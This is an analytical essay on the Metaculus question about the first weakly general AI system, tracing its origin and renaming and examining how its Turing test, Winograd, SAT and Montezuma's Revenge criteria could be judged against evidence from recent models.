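# The Metaculus Question on the Date of Weakly General AI: Its Origin and Resolution Criteria

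## What the question asks and where it came from

Metaculus is a forecasting website whose users predict public events for reputation rather than money. The astrophysicist Anthony Aguirre, the cosmologist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright founded it in November 2015, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism. In January 2020 Metaculus opened question 3479, which now reads: "When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" The question concerns a single system that can meet four tests, which is a narrower target than human-level AI, though some readers have treated the running forecast as an estimate of when human-level AI will arrive.

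The answer to a question of this kind is a date. Each forecaster spreads probability across a range of dates, reserving some for the chance that the event falls outside it, and Metaculus combines these forecasts into a community prediction. In July 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of 2 May 2027, meaning that the 1,663 forecasters as a group thought the event equally likely to come before or after that day. They gave it a 25% chance of coming before 28 December 2025, a 25% chance of coming after 9 May 2030, and a 1.5% chance of coming after 2200. The resolution criteria define what counts as the event. These are the written conditions that determine when a question has an answer and what that answer is.

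Metaculus lists the question as opening on 18 January 2020 and closing on 1 January 2200, and names its author only as Anthony. This is probably Anthony Aguirre. His EA Forum profile (aaguirre) describes him as a co-founder of Metaculus, and he has spoken publicly about the site's AI forecasts. He does not say in either place that he wrote this question, so the identification is based only on his first name and his involvement with Metaculus and its AI forecasts. The author's identity matters a little because the author has a vote in disputes over whether a system has met the criteria.

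A copy of the question's background text that circulates under Our World in Data's name, *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), describes "a stunning diversity of opinion" about when general AI may arrive and cites two expert surveys. In one, half of the AI researchers put the chance of "high level machine intelligence", roughly human-level AI, by 2040 at 50% or more, while a fifth thought the chance would not reach 50% until 2100 or later. In the other, the middle half of the combined distribution ran from 2040 to well past 2100. The author posed the question to get the Metaculus community to narrow these ranges "considerably".

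In April 2022 a commenter on Gaensbauer (2022), *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*, listed the middle half of the forecast for question 3479 as 2026 to 2044, a span of eighteen years. By June 2026 the range on Metaculus had narrowed to a little over five years, from November 2026 to March 2032. The forecasters probably don't deserve all the credit for the narrower range, since the surveys asked about human-level machines and question 3479 asks about four tests.

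Aguirre has since come to think that the valuable part of Metaculus is the work of turning something people want to understand into a question with a definite answer. He told Filan (2025), who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, that a decision rarely depends on whether Metaculus puts an event at 70% or 80%.

### The four tests

For question 3479 that work produced the following conditions, all of which one system must meet:

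1. The system must reliably pass the kind of Turing test set for the Loebner Silver Prize, an award, never won, for a program that fooled enough judges in the text-only test of the annual Loebner contest.
2. It must score 90% or more on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that readers resolve by using knowledge of the world, such as the large 2019 set WinoGrande or a comparable one on which people score at least 90%.
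3. Working only from images of the exam pages, it must reach the 75th percentile of human students (a score of 600 in 2016) on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, in a version from about 2015 to 2020, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
4. It must learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play at human speed.

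The system must also be "unified", which roughly excludes a bundle of specialised programs under one name.

According to the criteria, a typical college-educated person could complete all four tasks "easily". That is fair for holding a conversation or working out what a pronoun refers to. It fits the SAT condition less well, since about three in four students score below the 75th percentile, though those who went on to finish college would do better than the whole pool. The question can resolve without anyone proving this claim, but the claim shows that the author had in mind ordinary competence at several different tasks, without expert performance at any of them. The difficulty was supposed to come from requiring one system to do all four.

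### From "artificial general intelligence" to "weakly general"

The criteria once defined "an artificial general intelligence" as a single unified software system that satisfied the list of tests. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that can match people across more or less the whole range of intellectual work. Matthew van der Merwe quoted this version on the EA Forum on 8 October 2020, in a comment on Linch's *Some learnings I had from forecasting in 2020* (2020). In the copy under Our World in Data's name, the same sentence defines only an "AI system", and the title says "weakly general". The four tests and the explanation of "unified" are identical in the two texts, so the renaming did not change what a system must do to meet the criteria.

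The date of the change is less clear. The site was using the term AGI in July 2020, when Metaculus (2020) opened a companion question about when top forecasters would expect "the first Artificial General Intelligence". The new name appears in a dated source on 18 April 2022, when Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten discussed the forecast in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022). The post quoted the phrase "Weakly general AI" and explained that it did not necessarily mean a system equal to humans, let alone a superintelligence. Two days later the commenter on Gaensbauer's post listed "Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known" beside a separate "Date of general AI".

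Less than a week before Alexander's post, *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) still described the same forecast as one for "the first AGI". Metaculus may have changed the title within those few days, but Leong could just as well have been using shorthand. It is safe to conclude only that the title became "weakly general" at some point in the eighteen months between October 2020 and April 2022. The sources from April 2022 mention only the title, so the definition may have changed on a different day.

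The copy under Our World in Data's name is dated 18 January 2020, the day the question opened, but its wording cannot date from then if the October 2020 quotation is accurate. Some quotations on the EA Forum list only three tests, leaving out the Winograd schemas. This looks like a copying error, because the omission occurs in quotations of both the older and the newer wording, while van der Merwe's October 2020 text already has all four tests.

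### The dispute over the headline

Van der Merwe had pasted the criteria in reply to another commenter, Jacob Pfau, who had asked how far to trust "the Metaculus median AGI timeline". Van der Merwe complained that the conditions were quite different from any standard meaning of AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence, and added that it was unclear how many forecasters had read the fine print. If many had not, the median would mix forecasts about the four tests with forecasts about whatever each person took AGI to be, and no reader could separate them. Linch agreed that the definition was very different from the one the forum's community normally used.

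Pfau accepted the first point but doubted the second. He suspected that regular Metaculus users were used to checking how a question's working definition departs from its intent. He also thought more highly of the tests than van der Merwe did, at least of Montezuma's Revenge, without which he considered the question "far from AGI". His suspicion is plausible, since forecasters who ignore the criteria will tend to score badly. But he offered no evidence for it, and on a question that might stay open for decades, forecasters may wait years to be penalized for careless reading.

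The reply became weaker in the spring of 2022, when the forecast shifted sharply and the group of forecasters changed. According to a commenter on Leong's post, the median was about 2032 in August 2020 and had drifted to 2047 by October 2021. In April 2022 it fell back to the early 2030s within days. Leong took this as a sign that people should prepare for AGI to come soon, and suspected that recent research papers had caused the drop. Alexander pointed to the announcements of the image generator DALL-E 2, the language model PaLM and the Chinchilla paper on how to train models efficiently. Basil Halperin noted that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month, so the median might have moved because newcomers with shorter timelines had joined, not because anyone had changed their mind. Pfau's defence of "regular" users also applies least to newcomers drawn in by a burst of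 excitement.

Ryan Carey repeated the objection more sharply under the same post, writing that the criteria required one system to solve four tasks that were "already almost solved", and that meeting them would not be enough to automate all human work. Leong had partly conceded this in a footnote, writing that the tests were not quite what people mean by AGI, but that a forecasting site needs some objective criteria and a system that met these would have immense implications anyway. The first part of that defence is sound, because any question that a crowd can score has to replace a loose idea with something checkable. The second part is a separate prediction, which the criteria do not guarantee.

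People still read a great deal into the date despite the milder title. New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) jokingly treated the median as a countdown to the apocalypse and followed it as it moved from November to June 2032 in one afternoon. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) cited the Metaculus predictions for "weak" and "full" AGI as evidence that AGI "by some definition" might be only a few years away. Aguirre also told Filan that a Metaculus date for AGI of 2030 rather than 2035 makes "quite a big difference" to what people in AI safety think about. Misunderstanding what the date refers to is a more serious mistake for readers who give it this much weight.

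### The harder question

In the same exchange of October 2020, Pfau mentioned a possible remedy. Another forecaster, Matthew Barnett, had drafted a new question with Pfau's help and was still taking suggestions. This was probably question 5121, which asks for the date of the first "general" AI system, without the "weakly", though Pfau's comment does not settle the matter. However, Metaculus lists 5121 as open from 23 August 2020, more than six weeks before Pfau called Barnett's question unfinished. The listed date may belong to an early draft, since the criteria of 5121 rely on a test that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in September 2020 and mention a "circa-2021" model car, so somebody wrote or revised them after August.

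Question 5121 sets a higher bar throughout. In the March 2026 wording preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the Turing test lasts two hours, allows images and audio as well as text, and has judges who ask difficult questions to unmask the machine. Question 5121 replaces the Winograd schemas and school mathematics of question 3479 with 90% average accuracy on MMLU, Hendrycks's test of dozens of academic and professional subjects, and a high score on the APPS programming benchmark. Instead of playing the Atari game, the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, given suitable hardware and written instructions. The premise also changes from what a typical college-educated person could do easily to what "at least some humans" could do. Even so, Longterm Wiki summarises an analysis that repeats Carey's objection against these harder tests, arguing that a system could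 pass them and still lack the independence to replace human workers.

Forecasters have consistently expected the harder question to resolve later. In April 2022 the medians were 2032 and 2045. Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, found them about eight years apart, and in June 2026 they were June 2028 and February 2033. By December 2026 Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* gave a median of April 2030 for the harder question. The gap gives Pfau some support, since people who ignored the criteria and guessed when AGI would arrive would have little reason to answer the two questions differently. But the titles alone could explain the gap, because anyone would expect "weakly general" to come before "general". A better test would compare the median for question 3479 just before and just after its renaming, which left the four tests unchanged.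 Nobody can make that comparison without a date for the renaming.

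## Judging the Turing test and the Winograd schemas

The Turing test is the hardest of the four conditions to judge, because the criteria define it using a contest that no longer exists. Hugh Loebner launched the contest in 1990. Each year the judges gave a bronze medal to the chatbot they found most human-like, but no chatbot ever won the silver medal, worth $25,000.

### A prize that nobody awards

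The last traditional Loebner Prize final took place at Bletchley Park on 8 September 2018, with four judges, four programs and four human confederates. In each of four rounds, each judge exchanged messages with one program and one confederate for 25 minutes, then decided which was human. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver. Steve Worswick's chatbot Mitsuku won bronze but fell far short of that threshold.

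Mitsuku had reached the final through a much easier selection round of twenty fixed questions with no follow-up. It came second out of eleven programs in that round, even though it answered "Earth is the third planet" when asked for the third angle of a triangle with angles of 90 and 30 degrees (Martin, 2018, *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts*).

The format changed in 2019, when the contest became part of a public outreach event in Swansea, according to AISB (2019), the society that organised it. Visitors, including schoolchildren, chatted with seventeen programs, knowing that they were programs, and there were no confederates. The contest then ended. When Metaculus opened question 3479 four months after the Swansea event, the medal named in its criterion was no longer being awarded.

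The criteria require only the type of test used for the silver medal, so a system can meet the condition without winning the prize. But somebody has to decide which features of the old format matter, and the format was never very stable. In 2008 and 2009, judges had five minutes to talk to a program and a person side by side. The 25-minute rounds began in 2010.

Even the threshold for silver is uncertain. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) puts it at half the jury. Canterbury Christ Church University's *Who's there?*, written by a judge at what appears to have been the 2014 final, puts it at three judges out of four. The BBC's coverage of the 2015 final also gave a threshold of half the judges, but for the $100,000 grand prize. Half is the better supported figure, though a former judge's account is hard to dismiss, and the difference matters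 a good deal.

### Who has to be fooled

In clarifying part of the condition, Metaculus administrators noted that chatbots in past Loebner transcripts had faced Winograd schema questions, and concluded that the criterion means "an adversarial test conducted by reasonably well informed judges". In an adversarial test, the judges actively try to expose the machine. Circulating copies of the clarification are undated.

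The evidence for this reading is weaker than it seems. In 2018, at least, the organiser asked the programs Winograd questions in the selection round, where no silver medal could be won. The judges in the finals also varied in expertise. The 2013 panel was made up of four professors, including the AI researcher Roger Schank, while the 2015 panel had two journalists, a film director and a writer. A test with lay judges would therefore have been consistent with the contest's history. The administrators' reading is still sensible, because the criteria call for a system that passes "reliably", and a system that passes only when no judge knows what to look for hardly does that.

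Two related questions could have offered a precedent. One of them, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), number 8025, attracted only five forecasters and resolved as "Ambiguous" on 14 March 2025, probably because the prize had ceased to exist. If so, the resolution is not evidence of how good the machines were.

The other Metaculus question, number 73, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, drew far more interest, with 791 forecasters giving a 60% chance of a pass. In December 2024 it was closed to new forecasts and awaiting resolution, so it offered no guidance either.

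### The five-minute result

The best-known evidence that a language model can pass the Turing test comes from a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego. Each interrogator chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at once, on a split screen, and then chose which was the human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who used slang and knew internet culture, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time. Without the persona, they picked it 36% of the time.

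An interrogator who could not tell the machine from the person would pick the machine as the human half the time. A rate of 73% therefore means that the machine seemed more human than the actual people did. It also implies that the interrogators noticed some real difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. A judge who learned what the difference was could use it to identify the machine, which is one reason the administrators' insistence on informed judges matters.

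The figures allow a rough estimate of how the same model would do in a Loebner final. The calculation assumes that a program has the same probability of fooling each of four judges and that their verdicts are independent. At a probability of 0.5, the program fools at least two judges in eleven of the sixteen equally likely combinations of verdicts. The table gives the results for this case and for the two versions of GPT-4.5.

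| Chance of fooling each judge | Chance of fooling at least two of four | Chance of fooling at least three of four |
|---|---|---|
| 36% (GPT-4.5 without the persona) | 45% | 14% |
| 50% (indistinguishable from a person) | 69% | 31% |
| 73% (GPT-4.5 with the persona) | 94% | 70% |

A single contest is thus a poor measure of reliability. Under the two-judge rule, a program that judges see through nearly two times in three would still have a 45% chance of a silver medal, and one that nobody could tell from a person would miss it in almost a third of contests. To win silver nine times in ten, a program would have to fool each judge about 68% of the time if silver requires fooling two judges, and about 86% if it requires three. GPT-4.5 with the persona meets the first threshold but not the second. The criteria do not specify how often a system must succeed to count as reliable, so nine in ten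 is only an illustration.

The assumption that the judges are independent is also generous, because all four question the same program and a weakness that one finds may also be found by the others. In the extreme case where all four always reach the same verdict, they count as one judge, and the 94% falls back to 73%.

### Longer tests and better judges

A more serious problem is that the 73% comes from short chats with ordinary people, and may not hold in 25-minute sessions with judges who know how language models fail. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), which reviews this experiment and two earlier ones, points out that the conversations lasted minutes and that the judges did not know the people they questioned and were not recruited to be adversarial.

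The five-minute length comes from Alan Turing's 1950 paper, in which he predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this was a forecast and not Turing's criterion, which was whether interrogators would be wrong as often with a machine as with a man pretending to be a woman. In 2014 the University of Reading treated the forecast as a pass mark and announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to forgive its mistakes. Temtsin and colleagues think this trick strongly resembles the slangy young persona that Jones and Bergen had given GPT-4 in an earlier test.

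Temtsin and colleagues ran 37 games at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, in which an interrogator questioned a person and GPT-4-Turbo with no time limit. All but one interrogator identified the machine. This is weaker evidence than it looks that more time helps the judge, because the result is hard to compare with GPT-4.5's. GPT-4-Turbo is an older model, and it was told to answer "in formal language" in no more than two sentences, which is probably not how a student chats. The interrogators were also not experts. The researchers excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments, following Turing's remark that the interrogator should not be an expert on machines, whereas the Metaculus administrators ask for nearly the opposite.

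*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) also argues that longer conversations give judges more evidence, citing an experiment by Restrepo Echavarría in which interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine out of ten WhatsApp conversations of about seven minutes. But seven minutes is barely longer than five, and ten conversations are very few, so the result may reflect the model and its instructions more than the extra time.

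More recent evidence favours the machines but does not settle the matter. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model passed the Turing test in Finnish in an experiment run in May 2026. Each judge's questions went to both a person and the model, and the judge had to complete at least three rounds of questions before giving a final verdict. This minimum replaced the time limit that Jones and Bergen had used, but only 36 people finished the experiment, and they came from a university's database of volunteers. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) notes that some parties to the debate still deny that language models have passed the Turing test.

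Some evidence suggests that the choice of judges matters less than the administrators suppose. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) uses transcripts from what appears to be the Jones and Bergen experiment, in which 284 participants each completed eight rounds. A survey of the participants found no consistent relationship between accuracy and age, self-reported knowledge of language models or frequency of chatbot use. But people who say they know a lot about language models are not necessarily practised at exposing them. The survey makes it less likely that casual familiarity would have changed the result, but it does not show how four specialists would have performed with 25 minutes each.

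None of these experiments combined a recent model, long sessions and expert judges, so whether the condition has been met depends on how strictly one reads it. GPT-4.5's result would be very good evidence of a pass under the 2008 Loebner format, which used five-minute split-screen conversations, but it is at most suggestive under the 2018 format and the administrators' clarification.

### A question with an explicit pass rule

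Another Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), number 11861, avoids most of these difficulties by specifying its terms. The machine must converse with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. Both judges and confederates must have an expert understanding of current AI and its failings, and the confederates must try their best to show that they are human. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the confederates.

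This rule is fairer to a truly human-like machine than the Loebner rule. Suppose a machine indistinguishable from a person faces four judges and five confederates. Each judge has a five in six chance of ranking it above at least one confederate, which meets the 20% requirement. The chance that at least two judges do so is about 98%, compared with 69% for the same machine in a Loebner final. Question 11861's test is much harder, but its result depends far less on luck.

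In October 2025 the forecast for question 11861 was May 2029. Three months earlier, the median for question 3479 had been May 2027, even though that question requires three other achievements besides its Turing test. Different people forecast the two questions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that forecasters expected Metaculus to accept a much easier test for question 3479 than a two-hour interrogation by experts.

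### The Winograd schemas

The second condition is much easier to check, because it comes down to a score. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, such as these:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," "it" is the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small," "it" is the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader has to know something about objects and containers to tell what "it" refers to. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such sentences in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test, which he thought rewarded deception.

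The Loebner programs show how much a program's ability to imitate a person in conversation can differ from its ability to resolve Winograd schemas. One of the selection questions in 2018 described someone leaving a film for the toilet because "it" was too long, and asked what "it" was. Another asked what may be eaten if a chicken roosts with a fox. Momo was the only one of the eleven programs in Martin's transcripts to answer "the film" and "the chicken", and it finished eighth.

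The original collection of schemas had only 273 problems, and by 2019 language models with extra training were scoring about 90% on it. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI doubted that the models understood the sentences. Some of the problems could be solved by word association. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", for example, a program can match "they" to the lions just because "lions" and "predators" often appear together in the text it was trained on.

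Sakaguchi's team therefore built WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 problems written by crowd workers. To filter it, they trained simple classifiers on numerical representations of the sentences and discarded the problems these classifiers got right too often, reasoning that such problems contained a statistical clue. People scored 94% on the filtered set. The best model the team tested scored 79%, but the same kind of model, after training on WinoGrande, scored 90% on the original 273 problems.

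That gap explains why the Metaculus criteria require a "robust" version of the test, which rules out the original collection, where a system can reach 90% partly by association. The criteria also require that people score at least 90%, which rules out sets with so many badly written or ambiguous problems that a score means little. Unlike the SAT condition, this one does not limit how much a system may practise on similar problems.

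The published scores of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, fall short of the 90% that this test requires, although people sometimes credit the model with passing. On WinoGrande, the set that the criteria name, GPT-3 got 70% with no worked examples in its prompt and 78% with several, where guessing would give 50%. Its best score on the original collection was just under 90%, but OpenAI found that 132 of the 273 schemas had been in its training data.

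The first system to reach 90% on WinoGrande appears to have been UNICORN, also from the Allen Institute, which scored 91% by 2021. The institute had trained it on several sets of common-sense questions and then on WinoGrande itself. General models took about two years longer. GPT-4 scored 87.5% in March 2023, and Google's PaLM 2 reached 90.9% two months later without special training on WinoGrande. Later models' training data may have included some of WinoGrande's published problems, as GPT-3's had included older Winograd schemas, so a high score today is weaker evidence of understanding than it would have been in 2019.

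Vid Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom had helped Levesque develop the challenge, acknowledged in 2022 that AI systems had beaten it. In their view, large language models had disproved the challenge's assumption that a program would need common-sense reasoning to resolve the pronouns, so they did not conclude that machines had acquired common sense. This is a good objection to treating the schemas as a measure of general intelligence, but it does not affect whether a system meets the condition, which requires only a score of 90%.

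## Judging the SAT and Montezuma's Revenge

Like the Winograd condition, the SAT condition requires a minimum score that is not especially high. The exam's mathematics section is scored from 200 to 800, and in 2016 the threshold, the 75th percentile of that year's students, was 600.

People confuse percentiles with percentages of correct answers. In March 2026 Blockchain News, a cryptocurrency site, repeated a claim that GPT-4 had reached "approximately 75% SAT accuracy". The version of the exam introduced in 2016 had 58 mathematics questions, and a student usually needed to answer about two-thirds of them correctly to score 600. Requiring 75% correct would mean about five more correct answers.

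The "full" mathematics section includes both the calculator and no-calculator parts. Because the system gets only images of the pages, it has to read the equations, graphs and geometric figures itself, as a student does.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave its older model GPT-3.5 a mathematics score of 590, around the 70th percentile, and GPT-4 a score of 700, around the 89th. GPT-3.5 therefore just missed the threshold and GPT-4 cleared it easily. But OpenAI supplied the questions as text and added pictures only where a question needed them. The pictures made little difference, since a version of GPT-4 that could not see images still scored 690. That version could not even begin the test Metaculus describes, which supplies the questions only as page images. Leading models now routinely read printed pages, so the format is unlikely to stop them today.

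### The deleted limit on training data

The criteria originally allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data. Other mathematics problems were "fair game" if arguably distinct from SAT exams. The limit guarded against a system that had seen the answers, or had practised on so many past papers that it could recognise the standard question types without being much good at mathematics. A diligent student might work through about ten exams.

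This rule was reasonable for a system whose developers had chosen each collection of training problems themselves. It suits language models badly, because their developers train them on text from much of the web, where old exams and worked answers are plentiful. The College Board, which runs the SAT, published ten practice tests in the 2016 format, and one copy of each would break the limit. Developers also rarely disclose their training data in detail, and a developer who wanted to count the exams would have to decide whether fifty-eight questions on separate web pages count as one.

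Traders on Manifold, a prediction site where people bet with play money, noticed the problem. In the comments on Victor Li's market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one guessed that all current models had SAT questions in their training data, and that nobody would exclude them "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria". The trader had no inside knowledge, but the guess seems reasonable. OpenAI looked for exam questions that GPT-4 had already seen, scored the model with and without them, and reported the lower score. This helps to show that a model has not memorised a particular exam paper, but not how many other SAT exams were in its training data.

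Metaculus has since deleted the limit. It appears in the March 2023 copy of the criteria under Our World in Data's name but not in copies made in early 2026. Testers can now check the condition, but it no longer protects against memorised answers. Every exam from about 2015 to 2020 is older than today's models and may be in their training data. A tester could write new questions in the old style, but no students would have taken that exam, so it would have no 75th percentile.

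### Why the game was hard

Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 platform game in which the player guides an explorer called Panama Joe through an Aztec pyramid full of ladders, ropes, traps and moving enemies, collecting keys to open doors. According to TASVideos' *Montezuma's Revenge*, each pyramid in the Commodore 64 version leads down to a treasure room, and later pyramids move the walls and add enemies, traps and dark rooms. In the Atari version, the first pyramid has the 24 rooms that the criteria mention.

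The game became famous among AI researchers because reinforcement learning failed on it. DeepMind's well-known Atari system of 2015, for example, scored zero. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that lead to a reward, which in an Atari game means points. Many Atari games give points within seconds, even to a player pressing buttons at random. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, however, the player must climb down a ladder, cross by a rope, climb down again, jump over a rolling skull and climb up to a key before scoring anything. A random player almost never completes the whole sequence, and the program can't learn from partial progress because it earns no points.

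Random Network Distillation, which Yuri Burda and colleagues published in 2018, got around this by rewarding the agent for seeing something new. A fixed neural network with random weights turned each screen into a set of numbers, and a second network learned to predict them. Its predictions were good for screens it had met many times and poor for unfamiliar ones, so the agent received a larger bonus when the error was larger. This rewarded the agent for entering a new room even when the room held no points. OpenAI reported that its agents periodically found all 24 rooms and finished the first level.

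In 2020 DeepMind announced that another system, Agent57, had beaten the human baseline on all 57 Atari games in the usual benchmark. Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, thought this probably fulfilled a forecast from a 2016 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2021, and a 50% chance by 2026, that a leading laboratory could build a program to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games, though only about twenty people answered each version of the question. But the human baseline is a score from games of at most five minutes, and a program can beat it without entering every room in Montezuma's Revenge.

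### The 100-hour limit

By 2020, programs had found all 24 rooms, and the difficulty was doing so with little practice. The Atari emulator runs at 60 frames a second, so 100 hours of play is 21.6 million frames. The table compares this with the amount of play three reinforcement-learning systems used. The third, which Steven Kapturowski and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2022, is a more efficient successor to Agent57.

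| System | Frames of experience | Equivalent in play at human speed | Multiple of the 100-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Network Distillation, a standard training run | 1.97 billion | about 380 days | 91 |
| Agent57 | nearly 80 billion | about 42 years | 3,700 |
| Agent57's successor | 390 million | about 75 days | 18 |

The last two figures are how much experience the systems needed to pass the human baseline on all 57 games, and they may have needed less on Montezuma's Revenge. Passing the baseline also does not mean finding all the rooms. Still, if the most efficient of the three systems needed anything like its full budget, it used many times the permitted experience.

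A limit of 100 hours is generous for a person. Grace notes that the professional tester behind DeepMind's original baseline practiced each game for about two hours. People start with a large advantage because they already know that ladders are for climbing and keys open doors. A program that learns from the screen alone has to discover this by trial and error.

Forecasters overestimated how quickly scores on Montezuma's Revenge would rise. In early 2021, Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021) asked for the best score by February 2023 from a system without built-in knowledge of the game. The median forecast was 1.08 million points. The answer was 43,791, well below even the forecast's lower quartile of 137,000. Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues reported the same score in 2021 for Go-Explore, a method that remembers promising positions, returns to them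 and explores from there. Go-Explore had scored far more with built-in knowledge of the game, which may have misled forecasters. It also found its routes by restoring saved positions in the emulator, which a player on an ordinary console could not do.

The criteria refer to a "closely-related question", probably number 486, an older Metaculus question about the game. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), question 5460, asks when an AI will learn the game in under 30 minutes of play, or 108,000 frames. Question 3479 allows two hundred times as much play. The median forecast for question 5460 was July 2025 when 58 people had answered and January 2026 when 61 had.

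### From trained players to language models

Unlike earlier reinforcement learning agents, a language model starts with information about keys and ladders, and its training data probably includes text about Montezuma's Revenge itself. An informal test of Operator, OpenAI's early agent for using a web browser, showed that it has different weaknesses. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes a simplified imitation of the game's first level, redrawn so that Operator could recognise the objects. Operator identified the hazards and worked out how to use a grappling tool, but got stuck on a ladder because it could not detect that it was moving upwards. It finished only after its tester told it to keep pressing "up".

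The tester concluded that Operator satisfied the condition's "original intention" but conceded that the real game's visual and motor demands seemed far beyond it. That conclusion is too generous, because the condition names a particular game played from the screen, and seeing the screen is part of the task. The test does support the narrower point that understanding what to do in such a room was no longer the main obstacle.

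The most important claim is that a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, played through level 3 of Montezuma's Revenge. The source is a machine-written summary that describes a September 2026 video of this and attributes it to Joey Krug. If the claim is right, Astra got well past the point where most reinforcement-learning systems had stalled. But a second-hand description of a video is weak evidence, and this one does not establish which rooms Astra visited, how many hours it played, whether anyone gave it hints, or what harness it had.

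A model's score can depend heavily on its harness, the software that feeds it images, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of Astra on unfamiliar, turn-based games that come without instructions. Astra's best score was 62.7% with a basic harness, which let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests.

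In a third arrangement, Astra could run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. Similar programs would help greatly in Montezuma's Revenge, and they would arguably be within the rules if they worked from the screen, since the model would have built them itself. A harness that read Panama Joe's position from the emulator's memory would break the requirement of "just visual inputs", and so would a person who described the room to the model.

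### Pausing to think

Language models play video games slowly. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that an enthusiast had Astra play all of Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game, in 3,336 tool calls. A tool call is a request from the model to its software, for example to press a button. If the calls were spread evenly over the 24 hours, Astra made one about every 26 seconds. In that time, a rolling skull in Montezuma's Revenge would move for about 1,550 frames at 60 frames a second. A model this slow could hardly survive unless the game paused between its calls.

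The words "real-time play" seem to forbid freezing the game. Quick timing is part of the game, and a player who can freeze the screen before each jump has an easier task. According to the rules Grace quotes, DeepMind did not allow its human testers to pause, save or reload.

However, the criteria require "the equivalent of" less than 100 hours of real-time play, which suggests a conversion from some other measure. Reinforcement-learning researchers usually measure play in frames, and the emulator normally waits for the program to choose its next action. A strict ban on waiting would therefore exclude the standard way of running the systems that the author had in mind in 2020. Counting frames is the better reading, so a run could take weeks by the clock and still qualify if the game advanced by fewer than 21.6 million frames, including all failed attempts.

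Reloading a saved position is harder to defend because it lets a player practise one difficult jump repeatedly without replaying the route to it, which isn't possible with an Atari joystick.

### Learning from walkthroughs

The condition requires a system to "learn" Montezuma's Revenge, but a model trained on the web may already have maps and step-by-step solutions in its training data. Early programs failed because they could not find their way through the game, and a model trained on the locations of the keys can skip much of that work. A literal reading of the criteria would also rule out this knowledge, because it did not come from "just visual inputs".

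The wording also lends some support to the model's defenders. The author limited the training data for the SAT but not for the game. The phrase about visual inputs may describe only what the system receives while it plays. People read manuals and magazines too, and a player who has read the route must still time the jumps. On balance, the text does not clearly exclude a model that has read a walkthrough, though a run by such a model is poor evidence that it can explore.

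Evidence from other games suggests that Astra could have managed without the help. ARC Prize built its games to be new to the player and measured how many actions each level took. On 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it used about half as many. Those games wait for the player's move and behave the same way every time, so the result is good evidence that Astra can work out rules but little evidence that it can dodge the skulls in Montezuma's Revenge.

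The research group Epoch AI got a less flattering result when it had models play the card game Earthborne Rangers 10 or 30 times. The models had the rulebook and were told to take notes and learn from their mistakes, yet they showed very little sign of improvement. They included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are older than Astra, so the difference between the two findings may reflect a real advance between models. It may also arise because discovering a small set of rules is a different task from getting better at a long game whose rules are already known, and Montezuma's Revenge has elements of both.

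The criteria do not require testing a model on a copy of Montezuma's Revenge with its rooms rearranged, though this would help distinguish exploration from recall. A model relying on a remembered map would soon make mistakes, while one that had learned how the game works would need only some extra time.

### Finishing levels and visiting rooms

Reaching or finishing level 3 is a different achievement from the one the criteria demand, because a level ends when the player gets to the treasure room, and a player who knows the way can leave side rooms unvisited. TASVideos hosts an extreme example from the Sega Master System version, in which a player uses a ladder glitch to complete all 11 stages while skipping almost every room. Nothing suggests that Astra used a glitch, and the Atari version may not have this one, but a good walkthrough could still steer a model past rooms it did not need.

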